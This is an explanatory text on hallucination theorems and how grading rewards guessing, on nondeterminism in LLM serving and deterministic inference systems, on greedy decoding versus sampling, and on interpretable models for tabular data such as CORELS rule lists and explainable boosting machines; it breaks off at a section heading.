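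Kalai and Vempala assume independent documents that contain no errors and at most one fact each, a model that receives no prompt, and unseen statements that are all equally likely to be true. Real training data contain mistakes, which would probably increase hallucination. But the proof gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Despite the title of their paper, they write that it "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Further training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did become less calibrated after such training.

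The 300 in the formula makes the bound useless for birthdays, because each person has only 364 possible wrong birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a version that covers birthdays and allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. If a fifth of 100 million training examples each give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the training data, a calibrated base model must answer wrongly at least 18% of the time.

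"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also shows that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. A language model can serve as a recogniser if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from some correction terms, the model's own error rate is at least twice the recogniser's. The result also covers errors that come from a poor model instead of missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A different design removed this error in DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering and counts reliably.

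Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination under Kalai and Vempala's other main assumptions. Hallucination depends on whether the model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Suppose 1,000 of a billion unseen statements are true. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it falls on false ones, and if it concentrates on a few, those few are almost certainly false. With 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are then false. A larger training set does not solve this problem by itself.

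This conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is wrong for anything that follows a rule. For example, a program that has never seen 4,817 + 2,236 can still add the numbers correctly. The second is that a "fact" is anything that could appear in the source of the training data, so a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. Das and Srivastava tested a looser version of the conclusion on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more new text a model produced, the more of its output judges rejected as not being a review. They don't know whether the same holds for modern language models, and they suggest that feedback about whether statements are true could reduce hallucination even when a model keeps producing new ones.

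### A truth chosen to contradict every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make an argument that doesn't use probabilities. They treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and the truth as a function that gives the one correct answer. They say a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong no matter how many examples it has trained on.

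Their proof resembles Turing's. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. Then they define the correct answers so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the second model gets the second question wrong, and so on. In this small example, each correct answer is one more than the number in bold.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
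|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong. A variation of the proof shows that every model gets infinitely many answers wrong. The theorem holds for any architecture and any amount of training data, and Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

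The proof shows only that no single model can learn every possible truth from examples, which is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. By definition, any one computable truth has some program that gives every answer correctly. The truth a given model fails to learn may also be one nobody would ever ask about. Even infinitely many errors can be harmless. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million pages would be wrong infinitely often, and no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply in its title.

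Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or use a calculator, because that model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines how often a learner must be wrong when it sees correct strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. It proves that the answer depends on which languages are possible. For some collections of languages, the learner can bring its error rate down toward zero, although it never stops making mistakes entirely. For others, it cannot guarantee any error rate below 100%.

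### Answering "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers questions stored in a database, does well-formed sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, but it is much less useful than a chatbot, so the example does not show how many questions a system can answer without making errors.

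*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves a limit on that number. In a formal theory of ordinary arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a refutation and some have neither. No program that always stops can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that may run forever can do this by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time. A step limit like the agent's ensures that the search ends, but the program then has to abstain on some statements it could have settled with more time.

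The limit doesn't apply to simpler subjects. For example, a program can correctly answer every question in arithmetic that uses only addition, although Xu and colleagues note that the time required grows extremely fast with the length of the question. Imamura doesn't estimate how often a real chatbot would need to abstain.

Developers have a reason to discourage models from abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit at most. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance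 of being right is above 75%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Abstention removed most of the errors and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so permission to abstain is not enough unless the model abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

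Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy in which four leading models from 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

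Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in describing hallucination as fixable. Other work supports their claim that developers can train models to abstain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded models according to whether their answers agreed with retrieved documents. The models made fewer factual errors, abstained when uncertain, and kept their general abilities.

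### What the proofs establish

Each result depends on assumptions, and designers can change many of them.

| Result | Main assumptions | What a designer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | One method must judge every program | The program, by restricting it so that a proof is possible |
| Yampolskiy | An unaided person must predict every decision of a system smarter than anyone | The help available to the person |
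| Kalai and Vempala | Arbitrary facts and a calibrated model | Calibration, through further training |
| Das and Srivastava | No way to tell which unseen statements are true | Feedback about truth |
| Xu and colleagues | Any computable function may be the truth, and the model learns only from examples | The range of tasks and the use of tools |
| Imamura | The program always stops and is never wrong | How many questions it answers |

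Some limits are provably unavoidable. No program can solve the halting problem, and no program that always stops can settle every provable or refutable statement of arithmetic. These limits apply to all software, not just AI. The minimum error rate for calibrated base models is specific to language models, but most people use models that have had further training.

The unpredictability Yampolskiy describes is closer to being inherent by definition. If anyone who can predict a system's decisions counts as at least as smart as the system, then nobody can predict a system defined as smarter than everyone. A critic can accept this logic and still reject that use of "smart".

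Most of the remaining limits are trade-offs. A capped agent leaves some tasks unfinished, and a cautious model withholds some correct answers. How much this matters depends on the use. Giving no answer is better than giving a wrong drug dose, but no better than guessing wrong in a pub quiz.

If Kalai and his colleagues are right, models guess as much as they do because developers compete on leaderboards. Their proof about grading is about how that competition is scored, not about the models themselves. Their explanation would look doubtful if the main leaderboards began to deduct points for wrong answers and developers' models kept guessing as before.

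## Why the same prompt gives different answers, and systems that prevent it

When people call AI unpredictable, they usually mean that they asked a chatbot the same question twice and got different answers, which is a simpler problem than the one the theorems describe. This can happen because developers usually set the decoder to pick tokens partly by chance, which is a deliberate choice. It can also happen because the computer rounds numbers as it calculates, and on a busy server it doesn't always round them the same way, so the logits can differ slightly between runs. Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, removes the element of chance but not the differences in rounding.

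### Sampling with a fixed seed

With a fixed seed, a sampling decoder gets the same series of pseudo-random numbers on every run. In the example of tokens A, B and C at temperature 1, if the first number is 0.70, it falls in B's piece of the line, from 0.67 to 0.91. So the decoder picks B every time it uses that seed, though another seed might give A.

If all requests on a shared server draw from one series of random numbers, the number that a request gets depends on who else is using the service. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that avoids this problem by giving every request its own series. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that other requests could change seeded answers in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models on servers. The answers stayed the same as long as every request sampled with temperature,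 but they changed in all 20 tests where one other request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

Rounding can change the chosen token even when the seed is the same. If rounding moves the border between tokens A and B from 0.6652 to 0.6651, and the random number falls between those two values, the model outputs a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts for several models, chips and batch sizes. They were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

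### How rounding changes an answer

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, so they have to round some results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but only three digits fit, so the computer stores 1,250.

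Because of these lost digits, the order of addition matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 equals 0, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) equals 0.1, because the large numbers cancel first. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

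A language model computes its logits with a very large number of such additions, and the order of those additions can change from one run to the next on a busy server.

1. The number of people using the service at that moment affects how many requests the server processes together, as one batch.
2. The size of the batch affects which kernel the server uses and how the kernel divides its work. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models).
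3. The division of work sets the order of addition, and the order affects the rounding, so the logits change slightly.
4. If two tokens were almost tied for the highest logit, greedy decoding may now pick the other one.
5. That token becomes part of the text, and everything after it can be different.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the division of work with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two processors. If the batch has one row, each processor takes half of it, and the kernel computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer rounds each sum to three significant digits. Splitting the row gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time.

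A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give exactly the same outputs, but no user controls what the others send, so to each of them the output seems to vary by chance. People often attribute this variation to the GPU's many processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order. But the kernels that language models normally use to produce text don't add numbers in order of arrival. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, it got exactly the same result every time. The lab notes that outputs also vary with other users' requests on other kinds of chips.

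To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 texts and ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". The texts first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

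### How much the variation matters

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. But in longer chains of reasoning, a small early change can lead to a different final answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of two outputs diverging. On one set-up, a model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, after the same text, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

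Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, which means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. The two non-reasoning models varied by less than 2 points.

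These figures are partly due to the small size of the test, where one problem is worth more than 3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their wording. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Xin and colleagues gave models the same 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the load on the server. One model's text changed on 790 of the problems and its final answer on 33. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the changes mostly cancelled out. They matter little to someone comparing average scores, but may matter a lot to someone relying on one of those 33 answers.

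### What repeatable output costs

To solve this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. A request therefore gets the same result whatever other requests the server processes with it. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. This result shows that a language model's answers don't have to vary when it runs on a shared server.

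The lab also measured how much the new kernels slowed generation. It used a smaller model and vLLM, another popular open-source server program. Producing 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the new kernels, down from 55 seconds with an earlier version of them. The lab hadn't tried very hard to make the kernels fast. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that SGLang's developers then reduced the overhead from about 62% to about 34%.

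The overhead can be much larger than that. Zhao and colleagues timed one decoding step, in which the server produces one token for each of 32 requests. It took 19.4 milliseconds by default and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. These kernels are slower because no single way of dividing the work suits every batch. Always splitting the rows adds unnecessary work in a large batch, and never splitting them leaves processors idle in a small one.

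A request that needs repeatable output can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In tests by Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), reported in *LLM-42*, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second while running 11 requests at once. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

*Verify and roll back.* LLM-42 lets the server work at full speed and corrects the differences afterwards. Gond and colleagues noticed that the token chosen at any single step rarely differs between runs, and that most of the difference between two texts comes after the first token that differs.

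1. The server produces a few dozen tokens with its fast kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It then recalculates those tokens in a block of fixed size, so the order of addition is the same every time. This is fairly cheap because the computer can check tokens it already has in parallel, while it must write new ones one after another.
3. If the two versions agree, the user receives the tokens.
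4. If they disagree, the server keeps everything before the first disagreement, takes the recalculated token at that point, deletes the rest and continues from there.

LLM-42 applies the check only to requests marked as deterministic. When one of 11 requests was marked this way, it produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than the default.

*Padding.* Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, relies on position invariance, a weaker property than batch invariance. A kernel is position-invariant if a request gets the same result in any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. In symbols, F_n(PX) = P F_n(X), where F_n is the kernel for a batch of n requests, X is the batch and P is any reordering of it. Batch invariance also requires a request's result to be the same under F_n and F_m, for batches of different sizes.

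Most of the fast kernels are already position-invariant. CoRun therefore fills every batch up to the same size, for example 256, with dummy requests whose output it discards. It processes each user's prompt separately, so that prompts don't affect each other either. The decoding step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels took 32.6 with CoRun. On a quiet server, though, nearly all the work goes into dummy requests. With one active user and a batch size above 64, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

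Detent, a November 2026 system by Xin and colleagues, fixes the server's choice of kernel. They observed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and that output varies because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control this choice and sets them in advance. On two open models, generating a token with Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as by default, depending on the kind of traffic. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the default.

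However, the operator has to tune the settings to the expected traffic, which took roughly 10 to 20 minutes per workload. With settings meant for short conversations, one model took more than four times as long as it should have on long documents.

The developers of each system ran most of these comparisons themselves, and their results don't always agree. Gond and colleagues report that when every request needs deterministic output, LLM-42 still beats SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels in that situation. They measured more rollbacks than Gond and colleagues did, and LLM-42 had to discard up to 45% of tokens for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference may change which sub-networks the model uses. The comparisons also go out of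 date quickly. Xin and colleagues note that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on the newer SGLang version they used as on the version LLM-42 used.

Numerical variation is therefore not essential to language models on shared servers. Removing it caused a large slowdown in 2025, but by late 2026 the slowdown was modest for an operator with steady, known traffic. Few companies sell a service without this variation.

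### What a guarantee covers

A deterministic mode may still produce different results, because other things besides batch size vary on a server. The server may process a long prompt whole or in pieces. It may reuse saved results when a new request starts with text it has already processed, or it may have deleted them to free memory and have to recalculate them. These differences can change the order in which numbers are added.

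Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, formally define determinism for a fixed configuration, which contains the model's weights, the number format, and every aspect of the hardware and software that affects the computed values. A system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get exactly the same logits and tokens at every position both have reached. The sampler state includes the position in the series of random numbers, so a system that samples at a high temperature can meet the definition.

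They then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing logits bit for bit. On one Llama model, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating text token by token and reading the same text as a prompt. On Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, all four had mismatches in every kind of comparison. The table gives the share of matching pairs on Gemma3-4B, with vLLM and SGLang using the same family of attention kernels.

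| | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces | Writing against reading | Reused text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

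A mismatch here means that at least one bit of one logit differed, which often wouldn't change the text. Qin and colleagues don't think the mismatches are necessarily bugs. Still, an operator who switched on a deterministic mode would be wrong to assume that it worked for every model.

Vosti, their own system, matched in all 5,488 comparisons, 784 on each of seven models. Its developers also proved that it meets the definition. One part of the proof shows that scheduling and reusing stored text can't change a request's logits, and another shows that the kernels do the same operations in the same order. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and the proof has about 65,000. The proof assumes that the compiler and chip work correctly, and Vosti runs only on a single GPU. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs'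 default modes.

CoRun also comes with a proof, but its test was much weaker. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models and generated at most eight tokens each time. Thinking Machines Lab's texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. But the CoRun test also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which can reveal differences before they affect the text.

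None of these systems guarantees the same output if the type of chip or the software version changes. Detent's output also depends on its tuned settings, so retuning it for new traffic may change its answers. Xin and colleagues mention kernels by other researchers that give the same result when the number of GPUs changes.

Number formats with more digits make a model's answers more consistent across machines. Most servers use BF16, a 16-bit format. When Yuan and colleagues switched to FP32, which has 32 bits, the reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 contest problems was the same on all 12 set-ups, including both types of GPU. On the test of 500 problems, about 2% of its answers still differed on at least one set-up. FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. The team also made a variant that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

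Customers of a commercial service also can't keep its configuration constant. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists unannounced model updates and replaced kernels among the reasons such services' answers vary even at temperature zero. To reproduce an answer from last March, a court or a researcher would need the same weights, software and type of chip, which the provider may no longer use.

### What sampling is for

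If greedy decoding is fully repeatable, a user who wants five different slogans gets the same one each time she enters the same prompt. She can ask for all five in one prompt, but a sampling decoder gives her a new draft each time she repeats a request for one.

Sampling also makes it possible to take a majority vote among a model's answers. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors in separate samples are independent. The majority of five samples is then right about 68% of the time. Greedy decoding would give the same answer five times, so voting would add nothing. In practice the gain from sampling is smaller, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting makes it less accurate. Kalai and colleagues' remedy for hallucination, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, also depends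 on answers that can differ.

Training needs variety too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. A common method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If all the attempts are the same, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from them.

The same kind of training is a major reason to want deterministic inference. Developers often use one program to generate the attempts and another to train on them, and the two round numbers differently. The training program then adjusts a model slightly different from the one that made the attempts. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed bit for bit or when the lab applied a standard statistical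 correction. When Xin and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, its reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with the default software but rose to 0.84 with Detent. The attempts were still drawn at random, and in a separate test all 512 attempts that Detent sampled at temperature 1 replayed exactly.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference in general. On this view, a language model's ability lies in its whole range of possible answers, and a single greedy answer hides both things the model can do and ways it can fail. This is a good reason not to test a model with one greedy run, because a safety tester who sees one harmless answer learns little about a harmful one that appears once in a thousand samples. But the argument doesn't rule out repeatability, since random sampling can be repeatable too. The tester can draw a thousand samples, record the seed for each, and replay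 any harmful answer.

### What greedy decoding costs in quality

Developers who want stable output often set the temperature to zero, but this can make reasoning models less accurate. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model solved 61.7% of a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding (temperature zero) and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. With greedy decoding, such models easily get stuck repeating themselves or reach the token limit before they answer.

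Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often reasoning models get stuck repeating themselves. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. On AIME problems, every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%.

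They explain part of this with a simple model. Suppose that at some point in a proof, 70% of the training texts continue with the correct next step and 30% restate a known fact. The correct step is one of five, depending on the problem, and the language model can't distinguish which. Training then leads it to give each step a probability of 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it, returns to much the same point, and picks it again. In general, if an easy action such as restating a fact has probability p and there are n steps that the language model can't distinguish, each step gets (1 − p)/n, so the easy action is the most probable once n is large enough. Sampling gets out of the loop because it chooses one of the five steps 70% of the time, although usually not the right one.

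Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because raising it gets the model out of the loop but doesn't teach it the right step. The smaller models also still wrote longer answers than necessary at high temperatures. QwQ-32B, a better-trained model, looped in only 4% of its greedy answers, while a small model trained on its output looped in 30%. This suggests that reasoning doesn't inherently need randomness, and that greedy decoding exposes gaps in what a model has learned. But most models looped more on harder problems, so there may always be problems hard enough to make a given model loop.

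Sampling did better in other tests too. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a heavily compressed 32-billion-parameter model improved from 60.6% to 65.0% when the temperature rose from zero to 0.6. In *Scrouting* (2026), an agent that searches program code for the files relevant to a task had a success rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single sample at temperature 0.9. With greedy decoding, it usually failed to report any result, though the results it did report were somewhat better than those from sampling.

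Greedy decoding loses little accuracy on many ordinary tasks, and on some it is the most accurate option. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared it with sampling on 500 mathematics problems for five models and found an average difference of 0.0 points. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had a model write out nested expressions in a strict format and then rebuild them. The model's accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature zero to 13.9% at temperature 1, which makes sense for a task where one misplaced bracket makes the answer wrong. For questions about documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them, and a higher temperature did in the rest.

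Providers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the temperature setting and that DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it. The evidence on loops therefore comes from open models, most of them small, and may not apply to the strongest models.

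Greedy decoding reduces output quality, but repeatable output doesn't require it. An operator with deterministic inference can sample at the recommended temperature, record the seed, and reproduce the answer exactly.

### Repeatable but not predictable

Repeatability is useful for finding bugs and settling disputes. If a customer claims that a chatbot promised her a refund, the company can run the same request again to check. An outsider with the same model and set-up can also check that a provider ran the model it charged for. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a program whose logits are always zero, and which always outputs the same token, would meet their definition perfectly.

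Fixing the seed makes an answer repeatable but no less arbitrary. Suppose a bank's model would approve a loan applicant in seven samples out of ten, but the seed the bank chose produces a refusal. The bank will refuse her however often she applies, even though most other seeds would have led to approval.

People outside a laboratory also rarely repeat a prompt exactly, since they phrase the same question in different ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested more than twenty models on several wordings of each question, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" The main tests used greedy decoding. For 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a typical model answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. The share was 37% in a test of general knowledge and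 between 20% and 24% in two tests of mathematics.

Changing the wording had a larger effect than running the model again. In a smaller comparison of four models with greedy decoding, two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases because of rounding. With two different wordings, one answer was right and the other wrong in up to 16.4% of cases. Deterministic inference would eliminate the differences between runs but leave those between wordings about the same.

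Average scores hardly show how rewording a question affects a model's answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording the questions in TruthfulQA lowered GPT-4.1's share of right answers only from 76.3% to 73.7%. A company can therefore forecast fairly well what share of next month's questions its chatbot will get right, even if the output varies from run to run. It can't predict which ones, even with a fixed seed, because that depends partly on how each customer phrases the question.

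## Interpretable models against black boxes on tables of data

A bank that runs its model deterministically can reproduce a refusal exactly and still not know why the model refused. The easiest way to test whether a bank can avoid this is to compare readable models with black boxes on tables of data, which have a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, such as age or income. Many direct comparisons exist because people have built readable models for such tables for decades.

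### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the columns of a table have natural meanings. She has worked on prediction in health care, criminal justice, finance and electricity supply, and writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs a complete black box.

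Her main example is COMPAS, the re-arrest score that ProPublica investigated. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A program called CORELS produced the following list from records in Florida.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
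3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both false alarms and missed arrests. A person designing such a list might have guessed at the ages, but CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

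If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk mistypes 1% of answers, independently of each other, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three answers.

The example is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because COMPAS is a secret questionnaire that experts designed by hand, not a modern machine learning system. Matching COMPAS also doesn't show that the list is accurate enough to decide who gets bail.

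In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black-box model that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on FICO's data.

When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

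### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon effect. The name comes from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to data that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

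where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error someone will tolerate. If the best decision tree is wrong about 20% of applicants and θ is one percentage point, every tree that is wrong about at most 21% belongs to the set.

Rashomon sets tend to be large when outcomes are noisy. Two loan applicants may have identical rows, yet one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. No model can get both right, so extra complexity does little to improve accuracy. If many different models do about equally well, a simple one is probably among them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats an easy test, which is to run several unrelated algorithms on the data. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large.

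Even a thousand good models could all be complicated. Semenova and colleagues' proof that a simple one exists depends on certain assumptions, mainly that simple functions can closely approximate the complicated ones. Suppose a machine usually fails when an odd number of its 20 switches are on. That rule is easy to state in English, but a decision tree that predicts the failures well has to check nearly all of the about one million combinations of switches.

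The inference is also weak when there is little noise, because a model can then come close to perfect accuracy and extra complexity may pay off. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of a photograph of a chair, which always shows a chair. She accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks.

Even if a good simple model exists, it can be very hard to find. Breiman rated decision trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction. Rudin replies that the B reflected the limits of a 1984 algorithm, which used shortcuts to choose each tree's questions, rather than the limits of trees themselves, and that modern programs can find accurate small trees within minutes.

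Two of the many good models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about the applicant. If the bank picks the simple one, it can give her the true reason for its refusal, but another equally accurate model might have approved her.

### A prediction that can be added up by hand

A short list of rules is often too crude, and a linear model forces every effect into a straight line, so that each extra year of age changes the risk by the same amount. A generalised additive model allows a curve for each feature:

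prediction = constant + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k).

The first sum has one function for each feature, and the second has one for each of a few chosen pairs. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) learn these functions by adding many small corrections, each fitted to the remaining errors. A person can plot every function and read its value for any applicant.

Suppose a bank's model has four such functions, and an applicant earns £30,000, missed one payment last year and owes 60% of her annual income. The last column shows the same applicant owing 30%.

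| Term | Contribution | With less debt |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Income of £30,000 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| One missed payment | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Debt | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Pair: low income and high debt | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Predicted chance of default | 50% | 21% |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) converts the total to a probability. If the bank lends only when the predicted chance is below 25%, it refuses her now but would lend to her with the smaller debt. If she had instead made every payment on time, and that term were −0.3, the total would be −1.0 and the predicted chance 27%, so the bank would still refuse. A lender required to give reasons could take them from this table. These reasons explain the model's prediction but do not prove that paying off debt makes people more reliable.

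### What readable models cost

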